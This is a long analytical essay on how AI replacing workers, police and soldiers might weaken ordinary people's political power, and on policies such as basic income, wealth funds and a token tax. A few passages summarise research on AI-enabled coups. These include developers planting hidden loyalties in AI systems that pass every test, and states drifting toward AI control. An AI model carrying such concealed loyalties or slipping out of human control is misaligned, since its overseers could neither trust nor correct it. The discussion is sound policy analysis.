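This history is doubtful. Flemish townsmen on foot, armed mainly with pikes and clubs, destroyed an army of French knights at Courtrai in 1302, before handguns mattered in Europe. Guns did not bring freedom quickly once they spread. Louis XIV ruled France as an absolute monarch with a huge army of musketeers, and most European men could not vote until the nineteenth or twentieth century. Smith's later post on his blog Noahpinion, *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), fits this record better. He notes that the states that won wars in the age of gunpowder tended to be the best at collecting taxes, and cites Charles Tilly's argument that they built large bureaucracies to do it. That suggests guns strengthened governments at least as much as they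 strengthened farmers.

Like Harari, the historian Harold James starts from the state's need for mass armies. In a 2023 commentary for Project Syndicate, he argues that both world wars led to wider voting rights because states had to reward soldiers and their families. This is a more plausible account of how armies helped ordinary people than the idea that soldiers could have turned their guns on the state. If James is right, people gained power because the state needed them to fight, and automated war could take that power away again.

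The economist Brad DeLong (2026), in *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*, dates the end of massed infantry and cavalry's dominance to as early as the battle of Bussaco in 1810, about a century before most European countries let all adults vote. This is a problem for Smith's story about the battlefield. It isn't a problem for James's, because only the way armies attacked had changed, and states still called up more soldiers than ever in the two world wars.

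Smith's prediction does not depend on the history, however. Unarmed crowds brought down Hasina, so numbers can matter even without guns. Machines would remove the possibility that armed enforcers refuse to shoot.

His military forecast has held up well. In 2025 drones caused most daily casualties in Ukraine. The analyst Michael Kofman, quoted in Noahpinion, described a zone 20 to 25 kilometres deep in which drones and artillery can hit almost anything. Very little infantry remained at the front. But people still piloted the drones, which exposed them to jamming and enemy strikes, and fog, wind and rain made drones much less useful. Both armies still needed large numbers of people, though more of them worked as drone operators and in supply.

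Smith's prediction that machines will be cheaper than soldiers depends on rising wages. In the useless-class scenario, wages collapse, so a government could hire desperate people very cheaply. It would then want machines mainly because they obey, and it might pay extra for that.

### When leaders no longer need staff

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend the concern from soldiers to everyone who works for a government. They point out that anyone trying to seize power has always needed many people to cooperate, including officers to move troops, officials to issue orders and technicians to keep communications running. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. If AI replaced them, a head of government or a general could fill the same posts with systems loyal to one person.

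The people who build an AI system could also give it a hidden loyalty, so that it passed every test and later served them instead of the army that bought it. Alternatively, a few people at an AI company or in a government could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. None of this has happened, and all of it assumes AI that is more capable than people at most of the relevant work.

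The report is about seizing power, including in democracies, not about controlling people who have lost their jobs, but a lack of human staff would also help a ruler who already had power. OHCHR could reconstruct what happened in Dhaka partly because officials later described the meetings they had attended. A government that replaced its officials with machines would leave far fewer such witnesses, and its leader would have fewer people to fear when giving orders.

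### What machines do now

Automated penalties are the most developed form of automated policing. Speed cameras have long issued fines with little human involvement, and some governments now use similar methods for political ends. In 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou restricted the movement of 1,317 people by turning their Covid health codes red. Those people had money in rural banks that had frozen their accounts, and many wanted to protest. The authorities punished five officials for it. A handful of people had been able to restrict more than a thousand without sending riot police. But depositors still protested in the city that July, and a large group of men broke up the demonstration by force.

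A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2025 that police and approved members of the public in Iran could use an app to report cars carrying women without headscarves. The system then automatically texted the owner a warning that the police might seize the car, but seizing it still required officers.

Automated dispatch also depends on human officers. Chula Vista, California, has sent drones to emergency calls since 2018. The drones often arrive before officers, but a remote pilot flies them, and they cannot arrest anyone. Chicago used microphones and software for years to detect gunshots and alert the police. The city's inspector general found in 2021 that only about 9% of the alerts led officers to evidence of a gun crime.

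Ground robots have done less. New York's police tried a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023 and retired it within months. It could not climb stairs, and an officer had to accompany it. Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman in 2016, but an officer controlled it remotely. A remote operator can still refuse an order, though perhaps less readily than someone who can see the crowd's faces.

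Military systems have more autonomy. For decades, some ship defences have been able to fire at incoming missiles automatically, and Ukraine has experimented with autonomous drone swarms. UN experts suggested in 2021 that a drone might have attacked retreating fighters in Libya without an operator's control. The Pentagon's 2023 policy called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but did not require a person to approve each attack.

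Machines will probably take over fighting before they take over policing. Near a front line, an army can treat almost anyone who moves as an enemy, while police usually have to pick particular people out of a crowd, take them away alive and hold them for months. This difference protects people only if the ruler wants to keep them alive. It would not protect them in Frase's exterminism, where a machine that could only kill would be enough.

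### Drones in the hands of rebels

An obvious reply to Smith is that a government's opponents can afford cheap drones too. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, resistance groups used adapted civilian drones against it, and in late 2023 an alliance of armed groups overran many of its bases. Syrian rebels also used drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. If drones let small groups threaten soldiers, palaces and data centres, repression becomes more expensive, and the formal model of concessions predicts that rulers will pay people instead of repressing them.

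Smith expects war to need more capital and less labour, and thinks the winner may be whichever side can build more drones. Myanmar gives some support to this view, since the army acquired more drones and jamming equipment of its own and had retaken several towns by 2025. A government with factories and tax revenue, or a foreign supplier, can usually outproduce people who have lost their incomes. The rebels' victory in Syria is less clearly a success for drones than it looks, because much of Assad's army barely fought.

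Taking up arms also has a political drawback. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that security forces tend to unite against people who are trying to kill them. So while a ruler still depends on human soldiers, rebels with drones may fail to win defections that a peaceful crowd might have won. Once machines have replaced the soldiers, this drawback disappears, but the rebels face a stronger opponent. Cheap drones seem more likely to prolong a conflict than to give redundant people a reliable way to threaten their rulers.

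### Technicians, suppliers and obedient machines

Even a robot army needs people to build, repair and update it, and they can refuse too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company let it lapse. Suppliers can also refuse to sell parts. Noahpinion argues that China may be the only country to have mastered every part of the drone supply chain, so most other governments would depend on foreign suppliers, much as Niger's junta depended on Russian troops.

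Technicians can check a government by refusing to work, but their refusal takes effect more slowly than soldiers' does. A government can lose control the same day its troops refuse to fire, whereas machines that are already built may keep working for weeks or months after technicians walk out. Technicians are also fewer, easier to pay well and further from the violence, and some may not know how the government uses their work. Google's withdrawal did not end the Pentagon's project, because other contractors took it on.

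A more hopeful possibility is that AI systems would refuse unlawful orders, as language models already refuse many harmful requests. If a system did so reliably, it could protect people better than human conscience does, because every copy would refuse and a commander could not replace one with a more obedient copy.

However, a government that controls its own AI can train it to obey, or retrain an openly available model, and test the result in advance. General Xu's superiors could punish him, but they could not remove his objection before giving the order. Training an AI to refuse unlawful orders also gives less protection than it seems to, because a ruler who controls the legislature can make a crackdown lawful. Hasina's government relied on a legal curfew. An AI that refused to harm peaceful people whatever the law said would be safer for protesters, but governments have an obvious reason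 not to buy one.

### If jobs disappear before soldiers do

Automated policing might come too late to affect the first generation of redundant workers. Office work is easier to automate than policing, so millions of people could lose their jobs while police forces and armies were still almost entirely human. Those police and soldiers would have unemployed parents, children and friends, and might be as reluctant to shoot protesters as the junior officers in Dhaka. Voters and protesters would then have some years to win lasting protections.

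Mass unemployment could also make the police more loyal. An officer with one of the last secure jobs would have far more to lose by refusing an order, and plenty of applicants would be waiting to replace anyone who did.

Partial automation could weaken the check that human enforcers place on a ruler long before robots can make arrests. Suppose machines reduce the number of people needed to hold a capital from 10,000 to 500. Selectorate theory implies that the smaller group would be much cheaper to keep loyal. The ruler could also find 500 reliable people much more easily, whether relatives, members of the same ethnic group or foreigners. But each of them would be much harder to replace, and such a small, well-placed group could remove the ruler and keep control of the machines.

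## Voters, rival elites and who would hold control

If AI replaces office workers before it replaces soldiers, the first people to lose their livelihoods will still be able to vote and protest in large numbers. Past automation offers some evidence of whether displaced workers fight back and what they win. The outcome would also depend on whether elites want the same things, and whether they could themselves stay in control of an economy that no longer needed people.

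### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began to riot against threshing machines. More than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking followed across 45 English counties. People called them the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the fictitious name that labourers signed on their threatening letters.

Labourers threshed grain by hand in winter, separating it from its husks, and this work could provide up to half of their income in those months. Horse-driven machines raised output per worker about fivefold. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate the machines, then compared their locations with those of the riots. Riots occurred in 26.1% of the parishes with a threshing machine and 13.6% of those without one.

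That comparison could mislead in either direction, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared riots, and parishes with machines may have differed in other ways. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by their soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and how much wheat farmers grew depended partly on how heavy the soil was. Parishes with more heavy clay had fewer machines and fewer riots.

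The direction of this result is more believable than its size. In the simple comparison, each recorded machine is associated with about 0.4 more riots. The soil method puts the increase at more than six, though the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Many machines never appeared in a newspaper or a survey, so each recorded one may stand for several. Soil may also have affected unrest in other ways, for example by changing how much work farms had in winter.

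The riots happened without mass unemployment. According to figures from 1834, winter unemployment was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, with no difference in summer. Whether labourers had other ways to support themselves mattered more. Parishes near industrial towns, where people could find other work, had fewer riots, and machines had a stronger effect on rioting where landowners had enclosed the common land that used to support the poor. Under mass redundancy, people would not have the option of other work, since there would be no growing industry to move to.

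The labourers lost in the short run. Army units put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* found that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. Caprettini and Voth also cite research linking the riots to the political reforms that followed. But the Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and most farm labourers did not get it until 1884.

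Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems matter more as technology destroys more jobs, because unrest is much more likely without them. This is a reasonable reading of the episode, but the study does not test it. England already had poor relief in 1830, and Caprettini and Voth had too little data to measure how discontent with it affected the riots.

### How displaced workers vote

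Workers displaced by robots today can vote, and in Western Europe they have tended to move towards the radical right. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) estimated each person's exposure to robots from the jobs that person would probably have held before automation, how easily machines can do those jobs, and how fast the country was installing robots. More exposed people supported the radical right more, even after allowing for other known causes such as hostility to immigrants and globalisation.

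Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) found in *Political machinery* that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher where industry had adopted more robots. They calculated that he would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the preceding years. Trump won those three states by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, so many factors, including a small effect from robots, could have decided the election.

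Some people stop voting instead. One estimate from international survey data is that workers at risk from automation are about 12 percentage points more likely to support the far right but about 25 points less likely to vote. These workers differ from others in many ways, so automation may not fully explain either gap. But in an earlier paper, Anelli and the same co-authors found that exposure to robots left people less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics, which would give them a good reason not to vote.

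Neither reaction does much to protect people from redundancy. Radical-right parties usually campaign against immigration more than against automation, and restricting immigration does not itself give displaced workers any claim on the income from automation. PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* reports that Stanig suspects economic distress led to radical-right support partly because unions had declined. If that is right, office workers might react similarly, since few of those in private American firms belong to a union.

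### The public reaction in 2026

American voters showed in November 2026 that they could obstruct AI companies. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures on data centers in ten states, and the industry lost nearly all of them. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents mostly complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

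These votes are weaker evidence of anger about jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*, interprets the backlash as a reaction to class inequality, arguing that AI was supposed to upset the class order but has so far reinforced it. That may be part of the explanation, but people can also object to noise and higher electricity bills without having any opinion about class. The New Republic complains that news coverage has focused on side effects such as the strain on power grids and given too little weight to the displacement of workers.

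Polls suggest that worry about jobs is widespread. *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* (Conti, 2026) says that Americans' attitudes to AI mostly range from ambivalence to horror. *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that voters around the world have turned against AI over both employment and electricity. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61% were concerned about its energy use. People have probably voted on data centres rather than on jobs because a town can hold a vote on a building but not on whether a bank in another state hires graduates.

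Blocking data centres also gives people leverage that does not depend on their labour, because companies need land, water and power lines however few people they employ. But companies can build where local people are more welcoming or have less say, including abroad, so this leverage works best if many places refuse at once.

National politicians have responded cautiously. President Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails on AI, then told foreign leaders later in the month that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Members of Congress had put forward three major bills by early December, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), they would let the government evaluate and block dangerous models. The bills address fears about what AI systems might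 do more than fears of unemployment.

### Why a hiring freeze provokes less than layoffs

So far AI seems to have reduced hiring of young people more than it has cost existing workers their jobs, which may help explain why there has been no modern equivalent of the Captain Swing riots. When a factory closes and a thousand workers lose their jobs together, they know one another and know whom to blame. If a hundred firms each hire ten fewer graduates, a thousand people also miss out, but none can be sure which job they would have had or whether AI was the reason. They also have no workplace in which to organise and no employer to strike against.

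Most people also react more strongly to losing something than to not getting it. Parents may support a graduate who can't find work, and older workers who kept their jobs have little reason to protest. Americans under 25 vote much less than their grandparents, so politicians risk less by ignoring them.

Young people can still become a serious threat. The Bangladeshi students whose protests led to Sheikh Hasina's fall were angry about jobs they could not get. Unlike the victims of a hiring freeze, they had an obvious target in the court-ordered job quota. Peter Turchin argues that unrest becomes more likely when a society educates more people for good positions than it has positions for, because those who miss out are able to lead others. A long freeze on graduate hiring would create such a group.

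A hiring freeze also shuts out more graduates each year. After ten years, the oldest are in their thirties, when people vote more and may have children to support. People who find the scenario plausible would reply that ten years is a long time to wait for voters to react if surveillance and automated policing are improving. Sudden layoffs would be more painful, but people would be more likely to react while the government still needed human police.

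### Whether the elite is one group

Many rich Americans are both owners and workers, two groups that the useless-class scenario usually sets against each other. In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, an essay with the historian Nils Gilman, the economist Branko Milanović (2026) defines "homoploutic" people as those in the top tenth for income from work, for income from capital and for total income. They make up about 3% of the US population, compared with less than 1% in Mexico, where the rich mostly do not work for a salary.

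Today's overlap between the highest-paid people and those with the most capital income is fairly recent. In *Homoploutia*, Berman and Milanovic (2023) found that in 1950 only 10% of people in the top tenth for capital income were also in the top tenth for pay. The figure is now 30%, and they attribute a fifth of the rise in American income inequality since 1986 to this overlap.

People in this group have a salary to cover a bad year on the stock market and savings to cover the loss of a job. Milanović and Gilman (2026) put the group's average capital income at about $20,500 per person, or just over $80,000 for a family of four, in *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian translation of the essay.

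AI could take away the larger part of the insurance. Suppose such a family also earns $300,000 from work. If AI made both parents redundant, the family would lose nearly 80% of its income, and its capital income would have to rise almost fivefold to replace it. A family with $2 million a year from shares would lose only about 13% of its income if the same salaries disappeared. AI could therefore divide this class into people who own enough to keep their standard of living and people who depend on their pay.

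Milanović himself is not sure that the class would shrink. In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, he suggests it might grow, because people with high incomes can buy shares in the most profitable companies while their pay lasts. How much they can accumulate depends on how long that is. A lawyer with 20 years of high pay ahead could build up a large holding, but one who loses that pay in three years could not.

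Redundant lawyers, doctors and managers would make valuable allies for everyone else, because they know how to run organisations and often know the people in power. But they might side with those in power instead, because without salaries they would depend on their investments and so have a reason to oppose higher taxes on capital.

### Rivalry among the owners

Owners of capital also have conflicting interests. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that a model with only workers and capitalists is much too simple. He thinks spending on AI is crowding out investment in almost every other part of the economy, especially housing construction and manufacturing. Data centres employ very few people for the money they cost, so this shift in investment reduces demand for labour even where AI has not replaced anybody. Krugman expects slower wage growth instead of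 mass unemployment. If he is right, builders and manufacturers, as well as workers, are losing out to AI companies.

Milanovic argues in his essay that total profits can rise while the rate of profit falls. Suppose capital of 100 earns 10, a return of 10%. Investment in AI then raises capital to 300 and profits to 24, so profits more than double but the return falls to 8%. If AI also makes the original 100 of capital worthless, its owners are ruined, while the same 24 is a return of 12% on the remaining 200. Milanovic concludes that the discontented might include former capitalists as well as unemployable workers.

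He also doubts that the richest owners, whom he calls "techno-lords", would always act together. Some might lead the discontented to displace the others, as ambitious men did in the last years of the Roman Republic. He thinks the unemployable would become a political problem if they reached 15% or 20% of the labour force, even with a guaranteed income, because they would have little to do.

Competition among elites can help ordinary people when the competitors need their support. An opposition party has good reason to court millions of displaced voters, as long as elections decide who governs. An AI company that was falling behind might support a tax that hurt the leading company more. But rivals who do not need the public can ignore it. Milanovic gives the example of the struggle among Russian oligarchs after communism, and most Russians gained nothing from it while it lasted. Rivalry between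 states may make things worse, since it gives each government a reason to spend on AI and weapons before welfare.

The simplest version of the scenario, in which the owners of AI agree to abandon everyone else, is therefore unlikely. But ordinary people could lose out even without an agreement if whichever faction won did not need them.

### Whether law and democracy would still count

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that people who talk of a permanent underclass treat owning capital as the only thing that matters and ignore law and democracy. This is a strong objection to the popular version of the idea, in which anyone without shares by a certain date can never escape the underclass. A share is a legal claim, and legislators decide how heavily to tax it and whether the company can keep its monopoly. A voter who owned nothing could still help elect a government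 that taxed AI profits at 80%.

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* takes the opposing view. Money can easily buy machines today, but talent is harder to buy. A billionaire who wants to build a great laboratory or win a political campaign has to find gifted people and persuade them to help, and some refuse. If AI supplied the talent, money would be enough. The essay also predicts that prices would survive even in a very rich economy, because resources would still be finite and someone would have to decide who got them.

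This gives wealth more influence over law, but law still matters. A company with a million tireless lawyers and lobbyists could fight a tax much harder than one with a hundred, but a determined majority could still pass it. The main disagreement is about how long a majority could keep enforcing such decisions. Drago and Laine think institutions eventually follow power.

Krier probably has the better case for the first years or decades of mass unemployment. Welfare states long outlived the mass armies that helped to create them, and a government could not ignore a court while it depended on officials and soldiers who respected the law. His case weakens as machines also replace those officials and soldiers. It would fail if a ruler could ignore an election without objection from anyone whose help the ruler needed.

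*You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, dismisses the worry for different reasons. It describes rule by oligarchs as a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and unlimited plenty, and says people would be fine even then because Anthropic's Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. The essay is partly a joke, and it gives no calculation to show that the shoreline is tiny. It also relies on philanthropy, which recipients could not enforce.

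### How states could drift away from people

The argument so far has assumed that somebody would be in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, questions this. It argues that economies and states serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people to do the work. Nobody has ever seen a large society that didn't depend on people's work, so it is easy to underestimate how much this dependence matters.

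The paper identifies three ways in which a state depends on its citizens: they pay taxes, they staff the police and the army, and they write, interpret and apply the law. The usual account covers money and force but leaves out law. Human judges and officials use discretion, and ordinary citizens can more or less understand the rules. If AI drafted laws, advised legislators and decided most cases, the law could become too complicated for anyone to understand without AI help.

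Governments would have good reasons to let AI make their decisions. AI officials would be faster and cheaper than human ones and would not take bribes or build up their own power bases. A country that insisted on human decisions might also fall behind its rivals. A minister might, for example, have to regulate banks that AI runs, with one AI system drafting the rules, a second checking the draft and a third enforcing them. The minister would still sign the rules but would have no independent way to tell whether they were any good. Voters could still remove the minister, but the successor would inherit the same three systems.

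Kulveit and his co-authors stress that none of this requires a plot by people or machines. Each decision to hand some work to AI can be sensible on its own. Attempts to fix one part of the problem can make another worse. If a state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on companies, but they depend entirely on the state. They would also lose what economic power they had over the government as taxpayers.

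The paper describes a milder outcome, in which people remain rich but no longer decide much, and a worse one, in which they can hardly afford food. Both are conjectures supported by historical comparisons, and the paper has no model of how fast either would happen.

Much depends on how great a competitive disadvantage it is to keep humans in charge. Suppose two equally large companies grow at 20% a year with AI in control and 15% with human oversight. After 20 years, the company with human oversight would still have about 30% of their combined size. Customers, regulators or voters would have a long time to notice and change the rules. If the AI-controlled company grew at 50% a year instead, the other company's share would fall below 1% over the same period. In a war, being slower could do serious damage much sooner.

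### Borretti's argument that owners would lose too

The software engineer Fernando Borretti draws the bleakest conclusion in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, an essay from June 2026. He assumes, without claiming to prove it, that AI can do all cognitive and physical work better and more cheaply than people, and claims only that his conclusion follows from this assumption. He imagines the resulting society as a pyramid, with machines doing the work at the bottom, a very thin layer of owners above them, and the state enforcing property rights at the top.

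Borretti asks what purpose the owners serve, since they do not work and machines can manage their companies. Aristocracies once supplied army officers, but machines could fill that role too. The owners' wealth consists of legal documents that entitle them to a share of the profits. He argues that in a serious war the state would want their factories, and the owners would have no army to stop it from taking them.

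Borretti argues that a state with obedient AI would lose much less by seizing companies than a state does today. Countries that respect property now become richer than those that seize it, because expropriation discourages the people who run companies and invent things. An obedient AI would keep working for its new owner, so the previous owners would lose the protection that their usefulness gives them.

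In 2003 Russia arrested its richest man, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, and the state later took over most of his oil company. His great wealth did not protect him. But when President Harry Truman seized American steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, a functioning court protected the companies: the Supreme Court ruled against Truman within two months, and he gave the mills back. Krier and Borretti agree that property depends on law, as both cases illustrate. Krier finds this hopeful because voters can change the law, while Borretti warns the rich that a government might one day ignore it.

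Borretti may also underestimate the owners. If the company that built an AI kept some hidden control over it, the owners would have much more than documents, and the state might lose. Owners could also use their money to influence the government long before it had a reason to turn on them. Borretti admits this is the main point of disagreement, and says simply that the rich have less political power than people think.

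In his last step, the rulers lose control to AI. People are slow, need sleep and know much less than the machines that advise them. In a conflict, states whose leaders let AI decide more would defeat those that kept humans in command. Presidents and generals would eventually have only a ceremonial role, even if nobody wanted this.

That step is weaker than the others. Speed can be a disadvantage, because a state can destroy itself by reacting to a false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false. Selection among states is also slow, since there are only about 200 of them and conquest has rarely eliminated one since 1945. But Borretti is considering machines with far better judgement than Petrov's, and fear of defeat may lead a government to hand over decisions before it has lost a war.

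*Against the permanent underclass* shares Borretti's practical conclusion that accumulating capital would not reliably keep people safe. This undermines the advice that people in the AI industry give one another to get rich while they still can. Borretti goes further, arguing that even perfectly obedient AI would not solve the problem, because people would still depend on machines they could no longer resist.

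If these arguments are right, competition could cause the same loss of power even if the people in charge meant well, and the owners of AI might be the last to lose power instead of the ones who benefit. But this version needs much more capable AI than the original. AI that can replace clerks and police officers would be enough to make a human elite secure, but to make that elite unnecessary, it would also have to replace executives, generals and ministers.

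Owners who believed this would have a selfish reason to keep courts, elections and human officials strong. But a chief executive who hands over less to AI than competitors do may lose business this year, while the loss of control would come later and affect everybody. Executives can therefore see the danger and still have a reason to keep handing over more.

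## Policies meant to break the sequence

Few AI companies can slow down alone without losing ground to competitors, so most proposals for preventing the scenario rely on governments. Some proposals would keep people's work valuable, some would share income from AI with people who have no work, and others would limit what the state can do to its own citizens. Any of these policies could fail if its survival depends on people's ability to strike, vote and protest.

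### Keeping labour valuable

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine propose building AI that makes workers more capable instead of AI that replaces them. A person would set the goal, supply context and handle exceptions, while the AI did most of the work. Small businesses could adapt models to their own knowledge and run them on their own computers. Later, each person would have an AI agent that was trained on their judgement and taste and earned money in their name. The law would bar AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

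Drago and Laine also want better defences against engineered pandemics, hacking and AI that escapes control, because if AI seems too dangerous to distribute widely, a government may put it all in one national project. Whoever ran that project would control most of the economy.

This plan relies less on goodwill than the others, because companies and states would look after people they still needed. But employers have a reason to undo it. Suppose a worker costs $80,000 a year and a $5,000 tool doubles what the worker produces. The employer then pays $42,500 for the amount one worker used to produce. If an AI agent can produce that amount alone for $20,000, the employer will choose the agent. The tool protects the worker only while the agent is worse or more expensive.

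Drago and Laine accept that this is not a permanent fix. They want to keep people useful for longer, so that more of them acquire property, skills and political protection before that period ends. They expected it to take almost seven years for AI to become able to complete month-long software tasks reliably. Progress has sped up since they wrote, so people may have less time.

Another problem with personal agents is that they need something to sell. A plumber's agent might know which houses in a town have bad pipes, but a company with its own agents could gather that information too. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, prefers requiring developers to give outside firms deep access to their models. Those firms could then adapt the models to serve users' interests, without the security risks of publishing the models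 in full. This might give people advisers they could trust, but not an income.

Retraining is the more familiar way to keep people employable, and its record is mixed. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) reviewed more than 200 studies of training and other employment programmes and found that the effects were, on average, close to zero at first and more positive after two or three years. Programmes that train people for particular employers and industries have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz et al., 2020) found that participants earned between 14% and 39% more in the year after training. However, these programmes screened applicants for basic skills and motivation more strictly than a national programme for displaced workers could.

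RAISE US, an organisation co-founded by Gina Raimondo, is testing new kinds of training in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. It has more than $500 million, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). That is about $45 for each of the 11 million Americans who McKinsey thinks may need a different kind of work. Raimondo hopes Congress will copy whatever succeeds. But retraining helps only if it leads to a job that AI still can't do when the training ends, so it can slow the first step of the scenario but will not help once that step is complete.

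### Sharing income without work

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. That is around 13% of a $31 trillion GDP and nearly four fifths of what the federal government collected in 2025. If AI doubled the size of the economy, the same payment would equal less than 7% of GDP.

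Supporters often point out that the net cost is lower because many people would pay their $1,000 a month back in tax. That is true today but would be much less true in the useless-class scenario, where most people would have no income to tax. The payment would also replace less than a fifth of the median full-time American worker's pay, which is about $1,200 a week.

The best American evidence on how people respond to a guaranteed income comes from a trial by the research group OpenResearch, which Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund. For three years, it gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reported that those who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the comparison group and were about 2 percentage points less likely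 to be working or looking for work. They spent most of the extra time on leisure, and their jobs did not get better. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the gains then faded.

The trial suggests that a payment of this size would not make most people stop working. It cannot show how people would live if there were no work, or whether a government would keep paying, because the money came from a private group that had promised it for a fixed period.

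Alaska offers better evidence on whether payments last. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend's funding, which cut each person's payment to $1,022. The state supreme court let the cut stand in 2017 because the state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. One official was able to halve the payment even though nearly every adult in Alaska receives it and can vote, and many have jobs.

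A public wealth fund would give people a claim on capital, so their payments would not depend on yearly spending decisions. Drago and Laine suggest a fund that owns part of highly automated companies and must pay a set share of its income to citizens. At a 4% return, paying everyone $12,000 a year would require a fund of $300,000 per person, roughly what Norway has saved per person from oil. For the United States that comes to $102 trillion, more than all the country's listed companies were worth at the end of 2025. The government could not buy such a fund in advance. It could take shares in AI companies early, but the fund would become large enough only if those companies became enormously valuable.

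A fund of this kind concentrates ownership in the state, and a government that controlled it could use the income for something else. Giving shares to individuals avoids that, but people may sell them for too little. In 1992 Russia gave nearly all its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers for very little, and a few buyers became extremely rich. People without wages would be under even more pressure to sell, so the shares would protect them only if the law prevented a sale. Small shareholders would also have little say in how an AI company was run unless their shares carried votes.

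### The token tax

If payments replace wages, governments need something other than wages to tax. AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. *Position* proposes adding a percentage tax to those charges. With a 10% tax, a company that bills a customer $1 would owe the government $0.10.

Companies could cheat by under-reporting tokens, including those used in hidden reasoning. Under the proposal, the cloud companies that run the models would therefore have to check the count, first by trying to verify it from outside the model. If that failed, they would charge a standard amount based on typical use of that kind of model, as Norway does with oil companies. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model's inner workings. Only these audits work at present, and companies would resist them most because they expose trade secrets. A company that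 runs an open model on its own machines would escape all three checks unless governments also tracked the chips.

The usual objection to taxing AI is that companies will move to countries with lower taxes. The token tax partly avoids this problem because companies owe it where their customers are, so they can't escape it by moving a data centre abroad. It would also bring revenue to countries that have no AI companies of their own. But the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies, and it could do the same over a token tax. *Position* suggests that a large group of countries acting together, such as the EU, might be able to resist.

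A tax also makes AI more expensive, so fewer people use it and companies have less reason to improve it. *Position* would limit this harm by exempting small companies and starting the tax only after AI profits are very large. It would also tax only final consumers, so that businesses could keep investing.

That last exemption undermines much of the proposal. An insurance company that replaces its clerks with AI would pay no token tax, because it is a business buying a service, yet this is how most people in the scenario lose their jobs. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to raise money without slowing growth, but it does little to make employers prefer people to AI, which is the usual purpose of a robot tax.

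The revenue might also be modest. If consumers spent $500 billion a year on AI, a 10% tax would raise $50 billion, or about $147 per American. For the tax to fund the basic income above, consumers would have to spend $41 trillion a year on AI, more than the whole economy produces today. Because the tax is a percentage of the price, revenue would fall whenever competition made tokens cheaper, unless people used many more of them. The tax could contribute, but taxes on profits, capital or all consumption would probably have to raise most of the money.

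### Anthropic's plan for three levels of unemployment

Anthropic (2026) matches the proposals in its policy framework for the United States to the unemployment rate. It suggests some measures for now and others to prepare in case conditions worsen.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, training grants, temporary top-ups for people who move to lower-paid jobs, tax credits for firms that retrain staff |
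| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people whose benefits have run out or who never found a first job, rules to slow displacement |
| Above past peaks | New taxes, possibly including one on AI use; perhaps a basic income, public wealth funds or shares in AI companies |

The investment accounts would build on ones that Congress created in 2025, which start with $1,000 for children born from 2025 through 2028. Anthropic argues that they have to begin before job losses are visible, because the money needs time to grow. At 7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,400 in five years and $3,400 in 18. That would help a young adult but would not come close to replacing wages, as Anthropic acknowledges.

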